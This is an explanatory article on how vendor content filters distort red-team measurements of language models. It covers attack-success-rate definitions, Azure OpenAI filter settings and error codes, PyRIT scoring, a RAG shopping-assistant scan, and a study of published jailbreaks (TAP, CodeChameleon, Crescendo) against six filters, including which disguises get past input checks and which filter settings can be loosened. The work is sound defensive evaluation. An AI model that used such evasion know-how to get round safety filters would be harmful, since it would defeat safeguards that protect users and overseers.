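# How vendor safety filters affect red-team tests of language models

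## Vendor filters and the three things a red-team test can measure

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, usually with the developer's agreement, to find out what harmful output an attacker could get. The working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is structured testing for flaws, typically under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The field has no consensus on how broad these tests should be or how to assess their results. Testers mostly look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The most serious find is a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain.

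The main result of a red-team test is usually the attack success rate, or ASR. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 reported one. Some testers count attempts and others count harmful goals, so an ASR means little unless you know which was counted. The difference can be large, because an attack that works on 6% of attempts will work at least once in 50 independent tries about 95% of the time.

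Most people use a language model through a company that hosts it, and the company usually adds vendor filters, which are classifiers separate from the model that block prompts or answers. Input filters check prompts before they reach the model, and output filters check answers before they reach the user. A red team that attacks the hosted product therefore attacks the filters too, and a single attack success rate (ASR) for the product does not show how much of the resistance came from the model.

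### Blocks and refusals

A refusal occurs when the model declines to comply, as it learned to do in training. A block occurs when a filter stops a prompt or an answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same distinction in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which puts training on examples of refusal under one heading and content filters and other classifiers under another. The two look much alike to a user, who gets no help either way, but the difference matters to a tester because a disguise that gets past a classifier may have no effect on the model, and because the company will fix problems with each in a different place.

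Telling a filter's block from the model's own refusal in a log takes some care. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several media, counts an error message or an empty response as a system-level refusal. It counts a model-level refusal when the first 20 characters of the answer contain a phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". This method works only if blocks arrive as errors or empty responses, and at least one large product returns them differently. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when one of the company's classifiers stops an answer midway, the API returns a technically successful response with the stop reason "refusal". The model's own refusals come back as ordinary text, and only invalid input produces an error code.

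A test harness (the software that sends attacks to a target, records the responses and scores them) needs a separate category for blocked requests. A harness that only checks for errors would miss these blocks because they aren't returned as errors. One that searches for apologies could score an interrupted answer as a successful attack, because the few words before the interruption contain no apology. Anthropic also advises customers to have blocked requests retried on another Claude model. This is sensible for a business, but a tester who does it may end up grading an answer from a model that was never the target.

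### One request through a hosted product

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the safeguards of a hypothetical hosted assistant handle a request. The input filter checks the prompt first and either rejects it and logs the incident or passes it to the model. The model then answers or refuses. If it answers, the output filter checks the prompt and answer together and either blocks or releases the answer.

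Vendors also monitor accounts. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. All these measures, from refusals to bans, make up the safeguard stack.

Real products follow roughly this plan. In its developer guide *Safety checks*, OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. It may hold back an answer while it runs a further check, and if the check fails, the user sees no text. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if it carries on, usually for seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can also block a single end user and says it cannot currently undo such a block. A delayed answer is weaker evidence of a violation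 than it looks, because OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

Account monitoring complicates red-team tests because it responds to an account's history as well as the current prompt. Once the company suspends a tester's account, every later attempt fails regardless of its wording, and the ASR falls for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Clymer and colleagues propose testing bans separately. In their main evaluation, the system doesn't ban red-teamers but reports when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A second team, which tests only the identity checks, determines the size of the penalty.

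### The bare model, the filter alone and the complete product

The target is whatever the harness attacks. RUSI (2026), a London defence and security think tank, distinguishes an AI model (the trained network and its weights) from an AI system (something larger built with that model). The filter sits between the two, and a tester can attack it by itself.

Testing the bare model shows how it behaves without a filter. If the model still has its refusal training, the test measures how well that training holds up. If the developer has removed or reduced the refusals, the result is a helpful-only model, and the test measures what the model could do for someone who had defeated every safeguard. Reports do not always make clear which version was tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points to cybersecurity tests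 that Meta described as running "without guardrails", in which the models still refused requests. A low score there could reflect inability or a remaining tendency to refuse. Developers often teach refusal and helpfulness together, so a helpful-only version may not exist until somebody trains one for the purpose.

To test the filter alone, testers run it on labelled text and measure the share of harmful items it lets through and the share of harmless items it blocks (the false positive rate). This test takes few resources and is the right one for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show whether a prompt that got through would have led the model to produce anything harmful.

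Testing the complete product shows what an outsider with an account can get, which is probably what a customer most wants to know. But Bowen and colleagues point out that it gives only a lower bound on the harm, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. It also doesn't show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. A product that blocks everything dangerous might contain a harmless model or a very capable one, and the two call for different precautions. Their survey of the field in early 2025 found that companies rarely reported tests both with and without mitigations, and that outside evaluators mostly tested models with the mitigations on.

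A small experiment shows how much the three can differ. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) gave 970 prompts to a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without a separate classifier called Jev in front of it. They logged each prompt as blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output or answered. By itself, the model answered 527 of the 720 prompts labelled harmful (73.2%). With Jev as an input filter, it answered 17 (2.4%). But the number of harmless prompts that went unanswered rose from 3 to 27 out of 250, and Jev blocked 24 of those 27.

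Judged by itself as a classifier, Jev looked close to perfect, with an average precision of 0.997 (1 would be flawless). That figure doesn't show that about one in ten of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which its designers had chosen to look alarming, would go unanswered. A third arrangement blocked only the highest-scoring prompts outright and had Jev check the answers to those with middling scores. This let through 40 prompts labelled harmful, but cut unanswered harmless prompts to 10. For example, the input filter had blocked the harmless question "What is suicide?", while the check on the answer found nothing wrong and released it.

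The study counted a response as "answered" whenever it contained no stock refusal phrase. One of the researchers read 40 of the bare model's supposedly harmful answers and found that 34 were harmful, so the true starting rate was perhaps nearer 62% than 73%.

Vendor safety measures can also affect a test through the models used to run it. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common automated loop, in which one language model writes an attack, the target responds, and a second model grades the exchange and returns the result to the attack writer for another round. The attack writer and the grader are often commercial models that refuse some requests and may have filters of their own. If the attack writer refuses, the target faces fewer or milder attacks and looks safer than it is. If the grader refuses, the answer gets no score, as happened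 with 240 of 8,003 answers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026).

A vendor's filter can also serve as the grader, but it may count refusals as successful attacks. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same answers, and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 answers from Llama 3 that their human annotator did not count as successful attacks. Of those, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier received only the answers, which could mention a bomb even when refusing the request.

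### Multiplying the layers

For a single attempt on a product with both kinds of filter, the chance of success is a chain:

P(success) = P(passes input filter) × P(harmful answer, given that it passed) × P(passes output filter, given both)

This is always true because each term is conditional on the terms before it. In practice, people often have rates from three separate tests, which measure how often the input filter misses attacks, how often the bare model complies, and how often the output filter misses bad answers. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the layers fail independently, so that getting past one layer doesn't change the chance of getting past the next.

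Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with hypothetical rates. If a model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input filter blocks 70% and an output filter blocks 50%, then 6% get through (40% × 30% × 50%).

That 6% depends almost entirely on the three layers failing independently. If they all catch the same clumsy attacks, the weaker two add nothing to the best one and 30% get through. If each catches what the others miss, the figure could be zero. The same three rates are compatible with anything in between. Darapaneni and colleagues give reasons to expect shared failures: two layers from the same model family tend to fall for the same input, and a filter that can't parse Telugu in Latin script will probably be paired with another that can't either. Whether real defences overlap like this is an empirical question, and *How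 Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* includes a correlation analysis of it.

The small Qwen experiment allows a rough check of independence. Jev let 22 of the 720 harmful-labelled prompts through, and the model answered 17 of them. Independence predicts 16, from 22 prompts at the model's separate answer rate of 73.2%. The two counts are close, but 22 prompts is very few, and none had been written to get past Jev.

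The results differ for an injection hidden in retrieved text. The user asks an ordinary question, and the product fetches a document containing instructions that an attacker planted. In Darapaneni and colleagues' illustration, 80% of these attacks succeed against the model alone, 76% with the input filter added, and 42% with the output filter as well. These success rates imply assumed catch rates of 20% for the model, 5% for the input filter, and 45% for the output filter.

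The input filter barely helps because it checks the user's question, which is innocent, before the planted text joins the conversation. The output filter does better because it checks the answer, whatever prompted it. In the same illustration, the largest gain comes from having a second model with no permissions read untrusted documents and pass on only a structured summary. This lowers the figure to 4.2%, provided the attacker can't smuggle instructions through the summary. A filter's catch rate on direct attacks therefore doesn't show how well it works against hidden ones, and an average that pools the two doesn't accurately describe either.

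### Static and adaptive attacks

The Qwen experiment used a static set of prompts, which the testers reused unchanged against every configuration. Static sets take little effort to run, are repeatable, and make before-and-after comparisons easy. But real attackers use adaptive attacks, which they reshape for the particular defence they face, by hand or with an automated loop like the one Purpura and colleagues describe.

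The multiplication fails against an adaptive attacker, whichever rates are used. Such an attacker drops the prompts that fail and builds on those that get through, so the surviving prompts are selected to pass every layer at once. A filter that stops 97% of a static set may stop far fewer of these. The UK's AI Security Institute accordingly lists static evaluations and red teaming as separate kinds of evidence in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, and accepts red teaming of the combined safeguards or of single components. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving the red team full knowledge of the defences, or loosening the filters' thresholds to make the system easier to attack, since a determined attacker may put in far more effort than a hired tester. Loosening the thresholds tests the defences harder, but the resulting ASR does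 not describe the product as sold.

How a company responds to a finding also depends on the layers. Time to fix is the time from the report of a vulnerability to its repair in the deployed product, ideally confirmed by a retest. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that adds each new jailbreak to the training data of both the assistant and its classifiers, and updates them every 24 hours. Their safety argument allows a month to bring a rising risk back under control, a figure they call arbitrary. A real company could hardly promise either timeline without knowing which layer had failed, which it can't learn from a log that records only "attack succeeded".

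Three questions apply to each red-team test of a filtered product. The first is how the filters entered the test. They may have been on, off, or attacked separately, or they may have acted unnoticed on the attack writer or the grader. The second is how they changed which attacks succeeded and how many harmless requests failed. The third is how they affected the time to fix.

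## Microsoft's red-team tools and the Azure OpenAI content filter

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure OpenAI, and applies a content filter to them by default. It also publishes two tools for attacking language models. PyRIT is a free toolkit for professional red teams, and the AI Red Teaming Agent is an automated scanner, built on PyRIT, for ordinary developers. When either tool attacks a model on Azure, the score depends on how the tool records a blocked request.

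### The default filter

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filter runs every prompt and answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The classifiers grade the text's severity as safe, low, medium or high, and by default the filter blocks anything graded medium or high. The grade depends on how the text treats its subject. In the violence category, Microsoft rates a fictional scene that doesn't glorify violence as low, a request for instructions on hurting someone as medium, and terrorist propaganda as high. If the classifier grades correctly, the default filter allows the fictional scene and blocks the other two.

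Other classifiers give a yes or no instead of a grade. Those for jailbreaks in the user's prompt, copyrighted text in answers, and public code in answers are on by default. The classifier for indirect attacks (instructions planted in a document) is off by default, and it works only if the application marks which parts of the prompt came from documents. A retrieval product left on its default settings therefore lacks the only classifier Microsoft designed for planted instructions.

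Any customer can change the severity threshold, separately for prompts and answers, so that the filter also blocks low-severity text or blocks only high-severity text. Any customer can also turn off the jailbreak classifier. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the four harm classifiers or to set them to "annotate only", which means they grade the text but don't block it. Only what Microsoft calls managed customers may apply, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one. Most outside testers therefore can't remove the filter from a model on Azure.

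Test reports should list the severities that the filter was set to block, because the names of the settings are confusing. In the configuration guide, Microsoft calls blocking low, medium and high the strictest option. On another page, it labels the "low" threshold the least restrictive, even though it describes that threshold as flagging everything from low upwards. The phrase "filter set to high" alone could therefore mean either the strictest or the least strict setting.

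### What the interface returns

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how the software that sent a request can tell a blocked prompt from a blocked answer. If the filter blocks the prompt, the call fails with HTTP 400 (bad request) and the error code "content_filter". If it blocks the answer, the call succeeds, but the field that gives the reason the answer ended reads "content_filter", and the answer is usually empty. In streaming mode, the service sends the answer in segments as the model writes it and stops when a classifier flags the content, so the user may already have part of a harmful answer.

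If the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without it and adds an error note to the filter results. A test harness that ignores this note will record any harmful answer as one that got past the filter, even though no filter ran.

A tester can't conclude from the content filter's error code alone that a prompt was harmful, because false positives return the same code. In June 2026, dw-eastwind (2026), a developer building a quotation system for industrial safety equipment, reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that a routine product search had returned an HTTP 400 with the filter's code. This is one user's account.

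### How PyRIT and the AI Red Teaming Agent work

*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-part toolkit that Microsoft's red team had used in more than 100 operations. Datasets supply the prompts and some known jailbreak templates. Converters transform a prompt, for instance by encoding it, translating it or having a language model rephrase it. The target receives the result, and a scorer judges the reply using fixed rules, a classifier or another language model. Memory stores the whole exchange, including the prompt before and after conversion. An orchestrator runs the other parts in order and can send a single prompt or run a long automated attack loop.

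As a demonstration, the team had PyRIT attack Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. The game has ten levels, and each adds countermeasures such as block lists and input and output guards. With GPT-4o writing the attacks, PyRIT got the passwords for levels 1 to 4. The attacks tested the complete product rather than any single defence.

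The AI Red Teaming Agent packages PyRIT for developers with no red team of their own. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced it as a preview in April 2025. Microsoft supplies both a model fine-tuned to write attacks and a set of evaluators that grade the replies. The fine-tuning should make the attack model less likely to refuse than an ordinary commercial model.

A scan begins with attack objectives, which are harmful requests in plain language. By default, according to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, the Agent sends ten unaltered objectives in each of four categories, for 40 attempts in all. The developer can add strategies, and for each one the Agent also sends a transformed version of every objective. With one objective per category and four strategies, a scan makes 20 attempts, of which four are plain and 16 transformed. Microsoft sorts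 the strategies by the effort they take. Encoding a prompt is easy, having a language model rephrase the question in the past tense is moderate, and combining two strategies can count as difficult.

The Agent's ASR counts attempts, not objectives. The Agent handles only single-turn text, and its attacks are mostly static.

Two of the defaults also favour the Azure filter. The Agent's four standard categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) are the same ones the filter's main classifiers cover. Microsoft trained and tested those classifiers on eight languages, including all six that the Agent offers besides English, and warns that quality may vary in others. A default scan therefore tests the filter where it should be strongest. Developers can supply their own prompts, and probably should if their users write in languages such as Polish or Hindi.

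### How the tools record a block

When the content filter blocks a prompt, PyRIT receives an error. The function *pyrit.exceptions.handle_bad_request_exception* converts this error into a standard error message, but raises an exception for other bad requests. PyRIT then stores the reply with its error field set to "blocked", which Microsoft describes as a reliable sign of a refusal. If the reply is fully blocked, the refusal scorer returns "true" for refusal without using a language model. A partly blocked reply still contains text, so a language model scores it as usual.

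Whether an attack counts as successful depends on how the refusal scorer's result is used. One simple objective scorer in Microsoft's documentation inverts that result, so anything other than a refusal is a success. Under that scorer, a block would count as a failed attack and stay in the denominator of the success rate. This is a reasonable way to score a complete product, but "refusal" then covers both refusals by the model and blocks by the filter. To tell them apart, a tester has to check the error field in the stored messages.

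The Agent's output makes this harder. Each row of its scorecard shows the strategy, the category, the conversation, whether the attack succeeded, and a severity label with a reason. Microsoft's sample has no field for a filter block, and the guide doesn't explain what the Agent does with an HTTP 400. The sample row gives the reason "Refusal message detected in system response", but the decoded reply is an apology for being unable to open a file, not a refusal on safety grounds.

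Other harnesses classify outcomes differently. Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates model failures from failures in the run machinery and from cases where the grader produces no result. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* lists API errors as machinery failures. A blocked prompt on Azure is also an API error, so anyone connecting Inspect to Azure has to decide whether to classify it the same way. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* says that Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, excludes errored attacks from the attack success rate, counting them as neither breaches nor defences.

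*Error Signals*, the documentation for security company Palo Alto Networks' red-teaming product, describes the clearest way to handle filtered responses. The code that connects a target to the platform can report that the target filtered the response, and the platform then records the turn as filtered and does not retry it. Timeouts, expired logins and rate limits have separate signals. When a filter blocks the grader instead of the target, DataRobot's evaluation code marks the case as inconclusive and doesn't count it against the target.

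### An invented example with 100 probes

The choice of category can change the result a lot. In a hypothetical test, a harness sends 100 harmful probes to a hosted product, and the input filter blocks 45. The model refuses 35 of the 55 that reach it, answers 12 harmlessly, and writes harmful answers to the other 8. The output filter blocks 5 of those harmful answers, so the user receives 3.

| ASR | Calculation | Question it answers |
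|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 of 100 | How often does a probe get a harmful answer out of the product? |
| 6% | 3 of 50 | How often does a probe get a harmful answer when neither filter blocks anything? |
| 14.5% | 8 of 55 | How often does the model write a harmful answer to a prompt that passed the input filter? |

The 3% rate is the one a customer needs when choosing a product. The 14.5% rate matters more to whoever maintains the model or might one day remove the output filter. The 6% rate, which a harness produces if it discards every blocked probe as an error, is probably not needed by anyone. It can also rise when the input filter improves. If the filter blocked 20 of the probes that the model now refuses, the user would still receive three harmful answers, but the rate would be 3 of 30, or 10%.

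Azure returns an HTTP error for a blocked prompt but not for a blocked answer. A harness that carelessly discards errors would therefore drop the 45 blocked prompts, count the five blocked answers as failed attacks, and report a success rate of 3 out of 55, or 5.5%.

The 14.5% figure is also not the rate for the bare model, because the model never saw the 45 blocked prompts. Its rate over the full set could be anywhere from 8%, if it would have refused all of them, to 53%, if it would have given a harmful answer to every one, and nothing in the log narrows that range.

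To recover all three figures, a harness has to log whether each probe was blocked at input, refused, answered harmlessly, blocked at output, or answered harmfully and delivered. It also has to record whether the filter ran and which settings were in force. These records are enough to calculate the 3% and the 6%, but the 14.5% also requires a grade for each answer that the output filter blocked. Azure normally withholds the text of those answers, so a tester can't check whether all five were harmful or some were false positives.

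Annotate-only mode would solve this. The model would answer all 100 probes, the classifiers would attach their grades without blocking, and a tester could work out afterwards what the default settings would have stopped. One run would give the product's rate, the model's rate behind the filter and the bare model's rate. The mode wouldn't suit an adaptive attack, because an attacker who is never blocked has no reason to change tactics. Customers also need approval to use it, and Microsoft offers it only for models, not for agents (systems in which a model can call tools).

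An ordinary customer can still run a weaker version of the comparison. A request header can name a filter configuration that overrides the deployment's own. A harness could send each probe to the same model twice, once with the default settings and once with the jailbreak classifier off and only high-severity text blocked. The difference in results would show what the stricter settings add, but not how the model behaves with no filter. The tester would need to repeat each probe several times under both settings, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

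### One retrieval application, three models

A published test by a Microsoft developer illustrates these problems. In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025) ran the AI Red Teaming Agent against her own sample application, a shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor-equipment store. The application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a database for products that match the user's question and passes the best matches to a language model instructed to help customers find products. The application can use models from several hosts, so Fox scanned it with three models.

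| Model | Host | ASR (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Azure OpenAI, with its filter | 0% |
| llama3.1:8b | Ollama, run locally | 2% |
| hermes3:3b | Ollama, run locally | 12.5% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. The score is 0% with a filter and higher without one, but the model changed too. Gpt-4o-mini is a commercial model that OpenAI trained heavily to refuse. Fox attributes the Llama model's low score to safety training as well, in that case by Meta. She picked hermes3, a much smaller model, because it was described as "neutrally-aligned" and she wanted to see how easily it would produce something unpleasant. Separating the filter's effect from the model's would take at least one more row, either gpt-4o-mini without the Azure filter or hermes3 with a filter. Anthropic made that kind of comparison for its Constitutional Classifiers, testing one model with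 and without filters.

Fox also credits the filter with only part of the result. She reports that it caught many of the attacks, and that most of those it missed had gone through one of PyRIT's transformations. The model then resisted the rest. She would have expected gpt-4o-mini to score 0% on OpenAI's own service too, without Azure's filter, but she didn't test this. Her guess is plausible, and if it's right, the filter made no difference to the score, even though it blocked many prompts.

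The scorecard couldn't have settled the matter, because it counted both blocks and refusals as failed attacks. When Azure returned an error, the application caught it and replied that the message contained content "flagged by the content filter". The Agent treated this as an ordinary answer with nothing harmful in it. Searching the saved conversations for that reply would give the number of blocks, but it wouldn't show how gpt-4o-mini would have responded to the blocked prompts.

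The samples are also small. The hermes3 figure is seven successes in 56 attempts. If the other two scans were the same size, Llama's 2% was a single success, and a product with a true rate of about 5% would still score zero in roughly one scan out of 20. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but many are transformed versions of the same request, so the real uncertainty is larger. A gap as small as 0% to 2% therefore means very little. The 12.5% result probably does differ from the 0% result, but the comparison is between two combinations of model, host and filter, not between filters alone.

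Five of hermes3's seven failures came from the 16 self-harm attempts, and none came from the 16 hate attempts. Attacks seemed to work better when they transformed the prompt in more elaborate ways, with 2 of 24 easy attacks succeeding, 2 of 16 moderate ones and 3 of 16 difficult ones. With counts this low, one reply can move a rate by several points. The grading was also generous to the attacks. When asked about making a weapon, the model recommended a GPS navigator, and the grader counted this as a success because the reply was an attempt to help. Fox concedes that the answer didn't really explain how to make anything.

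### What a block can hide from a repair

The GPS navigator points to a weakness in the application. The application gives the model a list of products and an instruction to be helpful about them, and hermes3 worked the products into its answers to violent questions. In another reply, it designed a bag for carrying explosives. The application used the same instruction and product list when it ran on gpt-4o-mini, but the 0% result gave Fox no reason to look at them.

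On Azure, the weakness could stay hidden as long as the filter blocks the relevant prompts, then reappear when something else changes, most obviously the host. Fox's application can use Azure, GitHub Models or Ollama, and moving it to a local model to save money would remove the Azure filter. Changing the filter's settings can have a similar effect. Someone annoyed by false positives might raise the threshold so that the filter blocks only high-severity text, or a developer might send a header that selects a less strict configuration for certain requests.

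An agent can have different filter settings from the model it uses. Microsoft now calls a set of these settings a guardrail, and an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the model's. In an example from Microsoft, a model has violence detection on its inputs and outputs, while the agent built on it has a different threshold and no violence detection on tool calls or tool responses. A team that tested the model deployment and then built an agent on it would have to test again. An outage can also leave a single request unfiltered, since Azure lets the request through when the filter fails to run.

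The filter makes one kind of repair quick. For an application with a high ASR, Fox would first add Microsoft's content filter and rescan, hoping for a result near 0%. She is less hopeful about rewording the application's instructions, which she expects the more complex attacks to defeat. A customer can also tighten a threshold or add a list of blocked terms, and Microsoft says that a newly assigned guardrail takes effect immediately. In principle, the fix could take under an hour, plus the rescan. Fox didn't carry out this repair, so there is no measured time and no evidence that the rescan would have shown a result near 0%.

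A weakness in the classifiers themselves would take longer to fix, because only Microsoft can retrain them. Microsoft may not know about the weakness, since it says in its overview that it doesn't use customers' prompts or answers to improve the filter without their consent. If a red team finds a way past the Azure filter and tells only its own employer, the employer may block a new term in one application, but other customers' filters will stay the same.

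Microsoft advises customers to red-team their configuration and measure again after any change to a guardrail. If a repair changes only the filter, the rescan should also include a run with the filter at the weakest setting the customer can choose. If the harmful answers come back, the application still has the fault, and the developer can fix the application's instructions or choose another model before moving to a different host exposes the problem. The repair record should name the model, host and filter settings used in the rescan, because the time to fix applies only to that combination.

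## The CISPA study: published jailbreaks run against six filters

Fox's three scans couldn't separate the filter's effect from the model's, because she changed both at once. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, kept the model and the attack fixed and changed only the filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, they ran ten published jailbreak methods on seven models and had six filters check the prompts and the answers. They concluded that earlier papers may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice, because those papers had attacked models without filters.

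That conclusion seems right for the attacks as published. A small extra test in the final version of the paper shows that it is much less reliable for an attacker who accounts for the filter.

### How the test worked

Xin and colleagues built a test set of 417 harmful requests in ten categories of misuse by drawing from five existing benchmarks and removing near-duplicates. Each request has a harmless partner on the same topic. For example, the partner of a request for a bomb-making tutorial asks how bomb technology has developed over the past few decades.

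Five of the seven models are small ones that anyone can download (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters). The other two are OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The newest is the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so all seven were at least a year and a half old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Some attacks ran on only some of the models. AutoDAN cannot run on OpenAI's models because it needs access to a model's internals. Crescendo, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, ran only on OpenAI's models.

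The filters vary more than the models do:

- OpenAI's moderation API is a hosted classifier that developers can call from their own products.
- LlamaGuard and PromptGuard are downloadable classifiers from Meta. LlamaGuard looks for harmful content, and PromptGuard looks for jailbreaks and planted instructions.
- InjecGuard also looks for planted instructions, and its training aims to reduce false alarms.
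- GradSafe feeds the prompt to a language model and examines the model's gradients, the quantities normally used in training. It can check only prompts.
- The sixth filter is o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI. Xin and colleagues simply asked it whether a text described harmful behaviour.

Azure's filter isn't among them.

The target model answered every prompt, and each filter then marked what it would have blocked, much as Azure's restricted annotate-only mode does. This let Xin and colleagues score one set of attacks against all six filters. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 (a full and direct answer to the harmful request) counted as a success.

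The paper has four main measures, and each is a share of the 417 harmful goals:

- The original ASR is the share for which the grader finds the model's answer harmful, ignoring the filters.
- The detection rate at input is the share for which the filter flags the prompt.
- The detection rate at output is the share for which the filter flags the answer.
- The pass rate is the share for which the filter flags neither.

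### Readable attacks and disguised attacks

TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has one language model repeatedly rewrite a request, discarding weak drafts, until the target complies. On Mistral-7B, it had an original ASR of 98%. Its pass rate was 28% with OpenAI's filter and 8% with LlamaGuard. The Adaptive attack, which adapts to the model and not to any filter, had a slightly higher original ASR of 99% but a pass rate of zero with both filters.

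CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task, was harder for the filters to detect. On GPT-4o it had an original ASR of 71%. OpenAI's filter flagged only 10% of its prompts but 59% of the answers, which left a pass rate of 41%.

The difference comes from what the filter can read. TAP's prompts surround the request with a story or a professional pretext, but the request itself usually stays in plain English. Adaptive puts its requests into a template and adds a suffix found by random search, so its prompts look unlike anything an ordinary user would type. CodeChameleon's prompts contain very little that an input filter can recognise, but an attacker will normally want a readable answer, which gives the output filter a chance to catch it.

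Charts in the paper's appendix show the effect of this second check on Mistral-7B. If OpenAI's filter had checked only the prompts, CodeChameleon would have produced an unblocked harmful answer for about 40% of the goals and TAP for 28%. With the filter checking answers as well, the figures were 13% and 27%. Xin and colleagues' claim that stealthier attacks persist longer is plainly true at the input stage, but by the end of the pipeline only about three in ten of each attack's original successes remained.

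Against TAP, OpenAI's output check added almost nothing to its input check. It flagged 34% of the answers, but 29% of the prompts had passed the input check and 28% of the goals passed both. If the two checks had failed independently, about 19% would have passed both. The checks probably tend to miss the same attacks because they use the same classifier.

On GPT-4o, OpenAI's filter and LlamaGuard caught Crescendo mainly through its prompts. OpenAI's filter flagged 76% of the prompts and 10% of the answers, while LlamaGuard flagged 95% of the prompts and 11% of the answers. The grader found 43% of the answers harmful, so both filters missed most of the harmful answers. These results don't fit Xin and colleagues' explanation that the attack's final harmful output remains detectable.

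### Why the pass rate is not a success rate

The pass rate counts every sample that the filter does not flag, including those in which the model refused or wrote something useless. CodeChameleon on Vicuna has an original ASR of 12% and a pass rate of 81% with OpenAI's filter, so at least 69 of those 81 percentage points are attacks that failed even without the filter. DeepInception, an attack that nests the request in layers of fiction, has an ASR of zero on Qwen but passes OpenAI's filter 27% of the time.

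Xin and colleagues nevertheless compare pass rates directly with the original ASR. Their tables colour a pass rate green when it is below the original ASR and red when it is above, and they take the large amount of green as a sign that the filters are effective. They also notice that pass rates are higher for the two Llama models, and suggest that jailbreaks that succeed on those models are stealthier. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the Llama models refuse more often, and a refusal contains little for an output filter to flag.

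The paper does define success in a filtered product correctly, as a harmful answer that gets through with neither the prompt nor the answer flagged. The main tables don't report this joint success rate, but they do limit what it can be. Call the original ASR *A*, the pass rate *B* and the joint success rate *J*. Every joint success is both a harmful answer and an unflagged sample, so *J* can't be larger than *A* or *B*. The share of goals with at least one of the two properties is *A* + *B* − *J*, which can't be more than 1, so *J* must be at least *A* + *B* − 1. Together:

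max(0, *A* + *B* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*A*, *B*)

For Mistral-7B, the appendix charts also give the actual figure.

| Attack and model | Filter | ASR | Pass rate | Possible joint success | Actual joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, Mistral-7B | OpenAI | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP, Mistral-7B | OpenAI | 98% | 28% | 26–28% | 27% |
| TAP, Mistral-7B | LlamaGuard | 98% | 8% | 6–8% | 8% |
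| CodeChameleon, Mistral-7B | OpenAI | 42% | 64% | 6–42% | 13% |
| CodeChameleon, Mistral-7B | LlamaGuard | 42% | 20% | 0–20% | 1% |
| CodeChameleon, Vicuna-7B | OpenAI | 12% | 81% | 0–12% | not charted |
| CodeChameleon, GPT-4o | OpenAI | 71% | 41% | 12–41% | not charted |

The pass rate is close to the joint success rate when an attack nearly always works on the bare model, as TAP does on Mistral. The two differ widely for CodeChameleon, whose pass rate of 64% on Mistral corresponds to a joint success rate of 13%. The joint rate would have been 27% if the filter had flagged samples regardless of whether the answer was harmful. A filter that works at all should flag harmful answers more often than harmless ones, so CodeChameleon's true joint success rate on GPT-4o is probably nearer 12% than 41%.

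This evidence mostly supports the main finding, and for CodeChameleon the filters look better on the proper measure than on the pass rate. On Mistral, OpenAI's filter cut TAP's success rate from 98% to 27%, and LlamaGuard cut it to 8%.

The earlier papers "overestimated" jailbreak success only for products that people must reach through a company that filters them. Someone who downloads Mistral-7B can run it without a filter, so 98% is the right number for that person. The same goes for the other four downloadable models.

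Some of the paper's entries can't be right. PromptGuard flagged 99% of the prompts on GPT-4o from PAIR, a simpler relative of TAP. That should limit the pass rate to 1%, but the table lists 29%. The appendix charts also don't match the main tables for several attacks on Mistral, so the figures above come from cases where the two agree to within about one percentage point. The final paper keeps the main results from the December 2025 preprint by Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), including the impossible entry for PAIR. The main change is the extra test of an attack adapted to a filter.

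### False positives

A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a filter can catch every jailbreak by blocking everything. Xin and colleagues ran the filters on the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, with no jailbreak applied to either, and PromptGuard flagged every request, including the harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
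|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
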